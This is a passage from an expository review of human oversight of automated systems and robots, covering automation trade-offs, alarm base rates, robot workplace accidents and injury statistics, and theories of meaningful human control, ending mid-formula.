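"Situation awareness" is a person's grasp of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it in a navigation task partly automated by an expert system, a program built on rules from human specialists. When the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much control they had kept made a large difference. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking, in which people receive a machine's conclusions without working through the situation as they would to reach their own.

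Individual experiments of this kind are small, and their results are mixed. A meta-analysis of 18 of them, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation. This degree rises when a machine takes over later stages of a task, such as deciding, or more of any one stage. The meta-analysis then measured how closely the ranking matched the results, from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (exactly the same). The average was 0.51 for performance in normal operation, −0.34 for performance when people had to take over by hand after a failure, and −0.29 for situation awareness.

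More automation was associated with better routine work but worse recovery when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the farther it falls. The harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. A robot that chooses its own grasps would therefore carry more of this risk than a camera that marks parts in a bin for a human picker.

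Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the pattern holds in real workplaces. For *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they had expert operators perform realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, and the predicted trade-off did not appear. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of the effect. The disagreement is partly about what experiments can show. Jamieson and Skraaning hold that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks can't predict how people will perform in complex systems.

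### From cockpits to factories

There is little evidence from industrial robots themselves. *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, which tested people controlling a simulated robotic arm in normal and abnormal situations, notes that most earlier research on the question came from fields such as aviation and medicine. Results from cars are hard to apply to robots because they conflict. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies find an unsuitable mental workload in partly automated cars, while others find about the same workload as in manual driving.

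*Impact of Automation*, by Balfe and colleagues, provides some support for applying laboratory results to the workplace. Experts worked in a complex simulation at three realistic levels of automation, and the study confirmed only some of the findings from novices doing simple tasks. It therefore makes sense to consider each finding separately.

The limit on vigilance probably carries over best to factories, because it doesn't depend on conditions specific to a cockpit. Complacency should carry over wherever a supervisor has other duties and the robots perform steadily. However, participants in the 1992 experiment had at least two failures to catch every ten minutes, while a factory supervisor may wait all day for one. Slow takeovers matter less in factories than in cars or aircraft, because many robots can stand still while someone decides what to do. Skill loss is plausible but the hardest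 to confirm in a laboratory, because four half-hour sessions can't reproduce the effect of two years of watching on someone's manual skills and memory.

### One real alarm in a hundred

If people can't watch for rare events, alarms have to call them, but rare events also make alarms unreliable. Suppose that danger arises in 1 of every 10,000 robot cycles. A detector catches 99% of the dangers and raises a false alarm in 1% of the safe cycles. In a million cycles, this gives:

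| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No danger | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The probability that an alarm is real is therefore

P(danger | alarm) = 99 / 10,098 ≈ 0.98%

or about 1 in 102. The detector is good, but safe cycles are so much more common that even 1% of them outnumber the real dangers a hundred to one.

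At 600 cycles an hour, an operator would get about 48 alarms in an eight-hour shift, but only about one real alarm every two shifts. An operator who assumes every alarm is false will be right 99% of the time. If each check takes two minutes, checking them all takes more than an hour and a half of the shift. With 20 such robots, the operator would get two alarms a minute and couldn't check them all.

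Ignoring the alarms is reasonable as a prediction, but it can still be a terrible decision. A check that costs c is worth making if it prevents a loss L large enough that

L · P(danger | alarm) > c

which here means that L must be more than about 102 times c. For a two-minute check, the threshold is about three and a half hours of lost production, and a crushed hand is far worse than that. The operator should therefore check every alarm. But the cost of checking falls on the operator dozens of times a shift, while the benefit is rare and usually goes to somebody else. An operator who checks one alarm in ten, picked at random, reduces the share of dangers caught from 99% to about 10%, and may work for weeks before anything happens.

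A more sensitive detector would hardly help, because the problem is false alarms. Suppose the company adds a second detector and sounds the alarm only when both agree. If their errors are independent, the false-alarm rate drops to 0.01%, and about half of all alarms are real. However, the pair misses 2% of the dangers instead of 1%, and the errors probably won't be independent if both detectors are cameras behind the same dusty window.

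A machine that can stop safely should do so without waiting for anyone to judge the alarm. But false alarms will then stop it needlessly 48 times a shift, and somebody will be tempted to disable the sensor. Bainbridge recommends alarms for rare events that people must notice quickly, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", but warns that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators.

### Showing what the robot is about to do

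Many designers would start with the display. If it shows which part the robot will take, where the robot will move and the system's confidence level, a supervisor can object before the robot acts. Bainbridge gives the main argument for such a display. If people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. Otherwise, someone who disagrees with a decision can't trace back through the computer's steps to find where the disagreement begins.

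A robot that scores grasps by written rules could show its candidates and their scores, but with a pick every six seconds, people would soon stop reading them. A learned controller could show its planned path and a confidence figure, but not a rule that led to them. The confidence figure helps only if engineers have checked it against actual results. Showing what a robot intends to do seems more useful for slower decisions, such as a hospital robot's route or the order in which it will deliver its trays.

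More information can also worsen an operator's performance. Bainbridge cites a study in which performance fell with computer help, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's too. She also wonders whether people learn less from a display that is very easy to read, since they best remember information they have had to think about. A supervisor using such a display might then perform well in normal operation but badly when the display is wrong.

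Her advice that automatic systems "should fail obviously" is easier to act on. Automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. The motor-line robot's retries reduce calls for help, but if a batch of connectors is slightly too tight, the retries will hide the problem until they stop working. A display of retries per hour would reveal it earlier than a display of only finished motors.

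Some checks need no human judgement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends automating these checks and limiting what a system may do without approval, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need it. In the Siemens packaging trial, a scale under the box could probably have detected a second bag more reliably than a person watching a screen.

### Handing work back and staging failures

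Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practice on a simulator if manual control would be absurd. A factory could have its remote supervisors steer a robot arm through a few ordinary picks every day, or spend an hour packing by hand. This would reduce output somewhat, and the supervisors would probably be slower than the robot.

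The experimental support is fairly weak. In another experiment, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues alternated ten minutes of manual work, ten of automation and ten of manual work. Participants showed no lasting loss when they took over again, so short spells of automation do not seem to harm later manual work. But while a task was automated, they noticed only 25 to 50% of the small irregularities the researchers had built into it. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* varied the share of time that 30 people spent under automation from none to all. This had little effect on their awareness or performance compared with the level of automation, but it did change how heavy their workload felt.

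*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025 in settings relevant to industry, is more encouraging. It found that adaptive automation, which shifts work between people and machines as conditions change, reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. But adaptive automation gives people work when they have time for it, which isn't quite the same as scheduling work to keep them in practice. The case for regular manual work still rests mainly on the ordinary observation that people get worse at tasks they stop doing.

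Drills can cover the rare cases that an uneventful hour of manual picking won't include. According to Bainbridge, a simple simulator is enough to teach how a process normally behaves, but teaching fast and accurate reactions requires a realistic one. Unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so she recommends training general strategies rather than specific responses. Trainers can still stage events that they know about but the trainees don't.

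A company could also plant harmless faults in live production, such as a box with two accessory bags, and record whether anyone notices. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats oversight quality as something to measure in this way. If workers catch 12 of 20 planted faults, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39 to 78%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is better than assuming that anyone present is paying attention. The faults must look like errors in the product, because Bainbridge warns against artificially making the computer fail more often, which would lead operators to stop trusting it.

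### Fewer robots, and permission to stop them

Limiting the number of robots per supervisor keeps fan-out from being the only factor in how many robots each person oversees. The strongest evidence for such a limit is the finding that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. This finding also suggests that supervisors' other duties need a limit too, since a supervisor with ten robots and a second machine to run may notice less than one with fifteen robots and no other work.

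However, a very low limit on robots per supervisor could backfire. The participants who monitored well did it for half an hour at a time, and a whole shift watching one reliable robot is longer than Bainbridge thinks anyone can manage. She also describes a study in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit. The right number of robots would probably keep the supervisor moderately busy, with regular breaks. A company would have to find that number by trial, and could do so by planting faults and adding robots until the detection rate starts to fall.

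None of this helps if the supervisor hesitates to press the button. Douer and Meyer, in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, discuss the "responsibility-authority double bind", in which a company makes someone responsible for an outcome without giving them enough authority to influence it. An operator who needs a manager's permission to stop the line is in this position. An operator who may stop it at any time but loses a bonus for every missed target is, in practice, in the same position. Douer and Meyer also point out that a person with full power to override a system may still have little effect on what happens.

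Bainbridge mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. The operators were able to intervene, but whether they did depended on who was watching. Schedule pressure can also affect the decision, as when a supervisor leaves a robot running despite doubts about it because the shift is behind.

In the alarm example, checking everything takes about a fifth of the shift. A company that wants those checks has to pay for that time, leave it out of each operator's output figures, and accept that about 99 in 100 checks will find nothing. The evidence for this remedy is indirect, since none of the experiments above penalised people for stopping. But if a factory's records show that its alarms are mostly false and its operators have made no unnecessary stops in a year, the operators are probably waiting until they are certain.

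## What do robot accidents show about human intervention?

Intervening can itself be dangerous. A person clearing a jam or looking for a fault often has to go where the robot moves, and many of the people killed in robot accidents were doing this kind of work.

### Three early deaths

Robert Williams, 25, worked at a Ford plant in Michigan where robotic vehicles fetched castings from tall storage racks. In January 1979, while the system was malfunctioning, he climbed to the third level. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, he went to fetch parts by hand, but Judge Sullivan of the Michigan Court of Appeals wrote that he went in to investigate the malfunction. A one-ton vehicle was still running, and its arm struck him from behind and killed him. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for another 30 minutes, according to Layne (2023), in *Robot-related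 fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*.

The plant had a tag system, in which workers mark a machine as out of use before they go in. Hackaday reports that nobody had taught Williams to use it. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, his family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and a jury ordered its maker, a division of Litton Industries, to pay them $10 million. Litton eventually settled, and the Michigan Supreme Court refused to let it recover the money from Ford.

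In July 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, went to repair a faulty robot. Opening the fence around it would have cut the power, but Urada climbed over and then seems to have started the robot by accident. It crushed him against another machine. According to Hackaday, his colleagues were unfamiliar with the controls and didn't know that opening the fence would stop the robot, so they could only watch until somebody shut it down. Four years later the International Labour Organization cited a 1981 accident in Japan and blamed most robot mishaps on human error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. Human error is a fair description of Urada's climb, but it doesn't explain why his colleagues didn't know how to stop the robot.

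The third death, in 1984, is the best documented, because the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) sent a team to the factory a month later. The operator was 34, had 15 years' experience in die casting and had finished a week's course on the robot three weeks before the accident. The robot, a Unimate, took castings out of a machine, cooled them and put them in a press, in a 27-step cycle of about a minute. According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, he went inside the safety rail with an air hose, probably to clear scrap metal off the floor. The rail had an interlocked gate, but people could bypass it through gaps of 81 and 48 centimetres at the ends of the rail.

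The back of the robot pinned the worker against a steel pole. The company had put up the pole as a safety measure, to restrict the arm if it moved erratically. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest, and 10 to 15 minutes passed before a neighbouring operator wondered why the air hose was still hissing. Co-workers then tried to free him with the robot's hand-held pendant but failed. The director of manufacturing freed him with a pendant from another robot, but the worker died five days later.

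NIOSH concluded that the operator's own behaviour may have been the major factor, since he had been warned to stay out, both on the course and by his colleagues. However, Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) acknowledge in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* that neither he nor the management had noticed the hazard between the robot and the pole. The company later replaced the rail with a fence that closed the gaps, which would probably have protected him better than another warning.

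In all three cases, protection relied on people following a procedure they didn't know or chose to skip. Attempts to help also came late or failed. An emergency stop might have saved Urada. In the die-casting accident, however, the robot had already stalled, and the rescuers needed to know how to move it away.

### Newer machines, similar tasks

Washington State investigated a more recent death involving a laser-guided forklift, which drives itself around a warehouse. Layne recounts that the worker was trying to remove debris from the forklift when it restarted and crushed them. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* also mentions a piece of plastic that interfered with the robot. In 2019 the state published safety advice on such forklifts and on demolition robots after two accidents, one of them fatal (Claims Journal, 2019).

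Layne groups the forklift death with earlier ones in which a robot still had power because nobody had properly shut it down or locked it out. Locking out a robot means securing its power switch so that no one can turn it back on. In one of the earlier deaths, somebody accidentally tripped a light sensor and set a robotic platform moving. In another, a moulding machine that looked idle began its next cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for maintenance tools.

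Locking out one machine may not protect a worker where several robots work side by side. Wanda Holbrook died at a Michigan factory while inspecting faulty machinery. Khoury reports in *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker* that a different malfunctioning robot struck her head, and that her widower's lawsuit alleged it should never have been able to reach the area she was in. If so, switching off only the section she was inspecting would not have protected her.

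### How many people robots kill and injure

Layne, a NIOSH researcher, searched the US census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", and checked each result by hand. He confirmed 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017, or about 1.6 a year. In 32 of them, the robot hit or touched the person while moving under its own power. Maintenance was involved in 24 cases (59%). The records described the type of maintenance in 17 of those cases, and in 12 of the 17 the work was unjamming the robot, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

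These shares are minimums, because the short accounts in the census often leave out what the person was doing. Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases from 1992 to 2004 and 73% of those from 2005 to 2017, but this doesn't establish that maintenance became more dangerous, because the later accounts were longer and more detailed.

The total number of deaths is uncertain. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) gives an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, about half again as many as Layne counted over a longer period. Layne kept only cases in which he could confirm a robot's involvement, which may explain much of the difference. He suspects he missed some cases because his search terms didn't include "manipulator" or "autonomous mobile robot". Sanderson and colleagues called the 1984 death the first publicly documented one in the United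 States, although Williams had died more than five years earlier.

Injuries are far more common than deaths. The largest dataset, in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), contains 1,076 claims from one state. About 85% were for medical care only or at most a week off work. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents among the severe injuries that employers across the United States reported to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 and mobile robots in 23.

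Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped, which is plausible, but they had no reliable employee counts and so couldn't calculate injury rates. Their data also leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. Transport, warehousing and utilities together account for only 4 of the 1,076 claims, but this figure is of little use for judging big automated warehouses because the companies that run them may well be missing.

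### Would fewer interventions mean fewer injuries?

The case for autonomy is strong where robots work behind fences. A fenced arm cannot hurt anyone outside its reach, so a robot that clears its own jams makes people safer by giving them one less reason to go in. Evidence from Japan supports this. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found that accidents there most commonly happened because people entered the robot's working area for maintenance and inspection. Sanderson and colleagues describe a Japanese worker who climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part, the kind of job a better robot would do itself.

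The share of deaths during maintenance doesn't by itself measure how dangerous maintenance is, because that also depends on how long people spend on it. If maintenance takes up a share s of the hours people spend near robots, its death rate per hour compared with that of all other work is

relative risk = (24/17) × (1 − s)/s

where 17 is the number of deaths with no mention of maintenance. If s is 2%, maintenance is about 69 times as dangerous per hour. If s is 50%, it is only 1.4 times as dangerous. The death census doesn't record these hours, so the true figure could be anywhere in this range or outside it.

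Interventions account for a smaller share of all injuries than of deaths. Sanderson and colleagues cite a series of 36 accidents in Sweden, of which 15 happened during repair, programming or setting up and 14 during normal operation. In Ohio, 19% of claims involved a robot without power, and 21% came from overexertion, such as lifting parts while loading a machine, which better fault recovery would not prevent.

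To see what fewer interventions would do, it helps to split the expected number of injuries from them into three factors:

injuries = N × e × r

The expected number of injuries is the number of interventions, multiplied by the share in which someone comes within the robot's reach and by the risk of injury each time that happens. A robot that needs help every 5 hours instead of every 30 minutes needs a tenth as many interventions. The remaining cases are harder and the people who handle them have had less practice, so the risk each time may rise. But it would have to rise tenfold to cancel the gain, which seems unlikely if the company has a trained maintenance crew. It is more likely that the company will buy ten times as many robots, which would bring the number of interventions back to where it was.

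Remote help can reduce people's exposure to the robot, since a supervisor in another building can't be crushed. But a supervisor with only a partial camera view could easily restart a robot without knowing that someone is beside it. In another of the Japanese deaths that Sanderson and colleagues describe, one worker started a welding robot while a colleague was still within its reach. The person at the machine therefore needs a lock that nobody can override remotely.

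Some interventions also protect people. One Ohio worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and the vehicle moved and ran over his hand. The right response is to put the switch somewhere safer, because discouraging people from stopping the vehicle would also discourage the stops that prevent injuries. Workers also need to practice rescues. If a robot rarely needs attention, the people nearby may know no more about freeing a trapped colleague than Urada's co-workers did. A company can therefore try to eliminate routine entries while drilling its staff in stopping the robot and moving it off someone.

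Comparisons of workplaces with more and fewer robots give mixed results on the overall effect. Suresh and colleagues cite a German study in which exposure to robots led to a 4% decline in the physical intensity of jobs and a 5% decline in disability. They also cite research on developing countries in which injury rates rose during the first years of robot use and fell later. Neither result separates the effect of fewer interventions from the effects of other changes, such as robots taking over heavy lifting. The same problem would arise in warehouses, where a robot that brings shelves to a worker saves walking but may also increase the number of items the worker lifts per hour. Strains could then become more common even if nobody ever had to approach a moving robot.

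### Few records of robots that choose their own movements

Most of the 41 deaths Layne found appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, and 34 involved stationary ones. Suresh and colleagues classified 34 of their claims (3.2%) as involving an autonomous or automatic robot, a category that includes guided vehicles, which don't necessarily have a learned controller. They put 76% of claims under collaborative applications, but they define these broadly enough to include welding and material handling, so the 76% isn't a count of modern arms designed to work beside people.

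The datasets also end in 2017, 2020 and 2022, before trials like the one at Siemens, so a shortage of recorded injuries from learned controllers is very weak evidence that they are safe. If a robot runs for n hours without injuring anyone, the highest injury rate compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n per hour. Figure AI reported 1,250 hours of running at BMW. Even if nobody was hurt, the true rate could be as high as one injury every 417 hours. To rule out a rate above one per million hours, a company would need 3 million hours without an injury, which would take 1,000 robots a year at 3,000 hours each.

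Some of the old lessons probably still apply. After the 1984 death, NIOSH warned, "If the robot is stopped, don't assume that it will remain stopped". This advice is harder to follow with a learned controller, which may pause mid-task and then try something else after a worker has decided it is stuck. But a learned controller that can handle tangled or badly placed parts would also give people fewer reasons to reach in. We can't tell from the old records which effect is larger.

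### What accident reports would have to record

US injury statistics have had no separate code for robots, so researchers depend on keywords. Washington State's investigators also find their cases this way, according to NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*. Layne reported in 2023 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering robot codes. These would make accidents easier to count, but they wouldn't distinguish a taught path from a learned controller. Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number, which helps with the hardware but not with software that an owner can replace overnight. A report that could settle the question would need at least the following:

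- **The controller:** whether the robot was following a taught path, written rules or a learned model, with the software version and the date of the last change.
- **The person's reason for being there:** loading, cleaning, clearing a fault or passing by, and whether the robot had called for help.
- **The robot's state:** whether it had power, whether it was in automatic, manual or remote mode, and what started its last movement.
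- **The protection:** which guards and sensors were present, whether they worked, and whether someone had bypassed them. In Ohio, Suresh and colleagues couldn't tell in 55% of claims whether the robot had a cage.
- **The response:** who tried to stop the robot, how long that took, and how long it took to free the person.
- **The log:** what the robot's sensors detected and what commands the controller sent in the minute before the injury.

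With the log, investigators could check whether a learned controller's choice contributed to the accident or whether any powered arm would have struck the person. To compare accident rates, they would also need to know how many hours each kind of robot ran and how often people came within its reach, including on days without accidents. Companies that already count interventions could supply much of this data with little extra work. Near-miss reports would also help because near misses are more common than injuries, but a company that reports them conscientiously will appear less safe than one that doesn't.

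Privacy rules are another obstacle. Layne knew the type of robot in 30 cases but had to withhold it in 13 of them, because each of those types had too few deaths to publish. New kinds of robots will nearly always have too few at first. Statistical agencies could address this by grouping accidents by type of controller across many kinds of machine, so that the first few deaths involving learned controllers would be reported together instead of under "other".

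## What makes human control meaningful?

An accident log can show which command moved a robot's arm, but not whether anyone had enough control over the robot to be fairly held responsible for the injury. The usual name for such control is "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu trace the phrase to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks. The idea was that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and therefore morally responsible for them. According to *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), researchers have since applied the idea to cars, surgical robots, smart homes and medical diagnosis. Most people in the debate like the idea but still don't agree on a definition.

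### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Suppose a robot with a learned controller sets a heavy box too near the edge of a shelf, and the box falls on a worker. The engineers who trained the model never programmed that placement and couldn't have predicted it. The supervisor was helping another robot. The warehouse company had bought a system that passed its tests. People built, bought and switched on the robot, but none of them clearly deserves the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in 2004 and called it the responsibility gap.

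Human control can fall short even when the people involved have all the knowledge they need between them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes programmers who know a machine's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the people who deploy it. Those people accept the responsibility but overestimate the machine. In a factory, a supplier's engineers might know that a picking model makes mistakes in dim light and assume that the customer will check the lamps, while the plant manager accepts responsibility for the robot but doesn't know that the light matters.

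A company can close the gap on paper by naming somebody as responsible, usually the person nearest the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The operator takes the blame for a system she could hardly control, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. Douer and Meyer point out that designers often keep people in the loop for unexpected events that they may be unable to handle. If the warehouse supervisor had a stop button and half a second's warning, an accident report could accurately record that she failed to press it, even though she had little chance of doing so in time.

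Naming more people as responsible for a robot's actions narrows the responsibility gap. But if those people had no real control, they become crumple zones, meaning they take the blame for failures they could not prevent. A theory of meaningful control therefore has to explain when it is fair to hold someone responsible.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of ordinary human responsibility. It holds that people are responsible for what they do if the process behind the action responds to reasons and is their own. A person with agoraphobia who can't go outside to help an injured stranger doesn't meet the first condition, because even a very good reason doesn't change what they do. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. By this account, people who settle an important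 matter by tossing a coin are still responsible for the outcome, because they chose that method.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to actions that people carry out through machines, which gives them two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. They call the first tracking. The system has to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They take the exact sense of "respond" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For a reason R and the action A that it calls for:

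- if R held, the system would do A;
- if R did not hold, the system would not do A.

For example, R could be a person standing in the robot's way, and A could be stopping. A robot that never stops doesn't track this reason, and neither does one that never moves.

Both statements have to hold across a wide range of conditions, including some that haven't yet occurred. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background. A picking robot could go wrong in the same way. If every damaged carton in its training recordings had brown tape on it, the robot might learn to reject brown tape, and its results would look good until a supplier changed the tape.

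A system can satisfy tracking by following the reasons of its operator, or those of designers, programmers or lawmakers. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) uses Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal reasons, which are close to a single action, and distal reasons, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly and still fail to follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A packing robot could likewise place every item correctly while setting a pace that injures the worker who loads it.

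The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. In the dim-light example, the engineers meet one half of the condition and the plant manager meets the other, so no single person meets both.

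The tracing condition is named for cases in which responsibility traces back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of control when the car crashes, but is responsible for having decided to drink and drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to pilots, who normally defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot should check beforehand that the cockpit will let him act as he should, and designers shouldn't make that check unduly difficult. Similarly, a robot's remote supervisor could be expected to test the stop command at the start of each shift, provided that the manufacturer has made such a test possible.

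Neither condition guarantees a good result. If a factory owner knowingly runs robots at a speed that wears out the staff, the robots may track the owner's reasons very well. The owner then has meaningful control and deserves the blame.

### From conditions to working practice

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the two conditions into four properties that designers can use. Their examples were automated cars and hiring software, but most of the properties apply easily to robots.

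One property of meaningful human control is a "moral operational design domain", which describes where a system ought to work as well as where it can. For example, a hospital's delivery robot may be able to cross a ward at night, but the hospital has to decide whether it should do so while patients are asleep, and write the decision down.

People and machines also need compatible representations of the task, each other's limits and who is in charge. If a driver believes the car is steering but its software registers the driver as in control, neither is steering. A similar mismatch could occur if a remote supervisor hands control to a robot that is still waiting for her next command, though a stationary robot is a much less serious problem.

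The third property concerns what people can fairly be asked to answer for:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. A manager who approves every recommendation from hiring software has the authority to refuse but does not really assess the candidates.

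Finally, there should be explicit links between a system's actions and human decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people making a decision to know that they are responsible for its effects. They also want investigators to be able to trace any effect back to the decisions behind it. They acknowledge that this may be stricter than the original tracing condition.

A detailed log can still lack the information needed for tracing. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes the log of a robot that stopped when a worker was 1.5 metres away and the calculated collision risk was 0.70. The log shows that the robot would have slowed down rather than stopped at 2.0 metres or more, and would have carried on if the risk had been below 0.2. These entries help with tracking because they describe what would have happened under other conditions. An investigator can also follow the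 calculation from the laser scan to the stop. But the log would need to record who chose the 2.0 metres, and why, to help with tracing.

More recent frameworks include people other than the operator. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, sets out nine principles and arranges people by their distance from the machine. The user and the remote supervisor are closest, followed by designers and trainers, then regulators and society. One principle is redundancy, a backup in case control fails, which Calvert finds missing from earlier theory. The review covers defence, cars and healthcare but leaves out manufacturing, because work on meaningful control was more advanced in those three fields. There is therefore less experience to draw on for factory robots.

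Baum and colleagues wrote about software agents, but robots raise the same problem, since checking every action would defeat the purpose of having the agent. They propose that the person in charge draw up an agenda of rules, constraints, values and conditions for calling a human. The agent works within it, and the person later inspects the results and revises the agenda. For a picking robot, the agenda might forbid carrying loads over a walkway and require a call for any leaking package. A learned controller may not follow such rules, so Baum and colleagues list failures of translation and compliance as well as failures of specification and inspection.

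They also hold that the person who sets the agenda is answerable for what happens, even if not at fault, because that person had an earlier chance to take precautions. This seems sensible for the box that fell from the shelf, where someone would owe the injured worker an explanation even if nobody deserved punishment.

### Three robots

A fenced welding robot works unattended through the night. It can't recognise a person, but it can still satisfy tracking, because designers may change the surroundings instead of the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a separate lane for automated vehicles that can't deal safely with cyclists. The fence likewise keeps people away from the welding arm. Opening the gate cuts the power, so the arm stops for the most important reason, that someone may be about to enter. Tracing also holds if a safety engineer at the plant understands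 the arm and its fence and accepts having to answer for an injury. Human control is then meaningful even if nobody intervenes for months.

This kind of control can lapse without anyone noticing. In the die-casting accident of 1984, tracking had failed because the gaps in the rail let a person get inside while the robot kept moving. Tracing had also failed because nobody had recognised the danger from the steel pole. A well-designed cell can end up in a similar state if the engineer who understood it retires and nobody else learns why the fence stands where it does.

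The second case is a remote supervisor who gets 400 requests in a shift, each with a proposed grasp, and approves every one with a click. Each click starts a waiting robot, so she intervenes 400 times. But she would have approved a wrong request too, so her clicks don't help the robot track anybody's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote Horowitz and Scharre, who describe this role as "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

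A supervisor who approves a robot's grasps may be formally free to refuse, but she cannot judge a request when the picture is blurred or the company expects an answer within three seconds. Her responsibility should then be small, but the log has her name next to every grasp. If a grasp injures someone, that record will make her a crumple zone, taking the blame for a decision she was unable to judge.

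Other people may still have meaningful control over the robot. If engineers have restricted it to light, soft goods and tested its grasps thoroughly, its behavior tracks their reasons, and the supervisor's click adds nothing. The company should then either remove the click or make it useful. It could send her only the doubtful cases, give her a second camera view and enough time, and include some bad requests to see whether she refuses them. Without bad requests, her record of approving all 400 requests doesn't by itself prove that she is careless, because a careful supervisor would also have approved them.

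Surgical robots mostly leave control with the surgeon. Calvert, summarising a 2019 paper by Ficuciello and colleagues, describes robots that copy the surgeon's movements under her direct supervision and that she can override at any moment. If she understands the instrument, this arrangement satisfies both conditions fairly easily.

Whether human control is meaningful is harder to judge when the robot can resist the operator's movements. Suppose a surgeon marks a zone around an artery on a scan before an operation, and the robot resists any movement into that zone. The surgeon and the robot then share control. Usually the resistance serves her purpose by stopping a slip of the hand. But if the artery has moved five millimetres since the scan, the robot is protecting the wrong place and may keep her from reaching a bleeding vessel. Its behaviour still follows the coordinates she gave it but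 no longer tracks her reason for choosing them.

To keep meaningful control, the surgeon must be able to tell that the robot is resisting, know why, and push through the resistance or switch it off. If the barrier is too stiff, she can't correct the robot, and if it is too soft, it won't stop a slip, so designers would have to test how stiff to make it.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 people overtook traffic in a driving simulator. In some trials, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel throughout. In others, the automation gave way completely once the driver turned the wheel hard enough. In every automated trial, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, so the driver had to act. The more the two forces conflicted, the less drivers felt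 that the car understood them. Resistance to their steering reduced their sense of control, while gentle guidance that matched their intentions increased it. The participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from a university, and the researchers treat the findings as preliminary. A surgeon who has trained on one device for years may interpret its resistance much better than these drivers interpreted the car's.

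### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model expresses a person's share in an outcome as a number from 0 to 1. It uses entropy, a measure from information theory of how uncertain something is. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain result has an entropy of 0. The human share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

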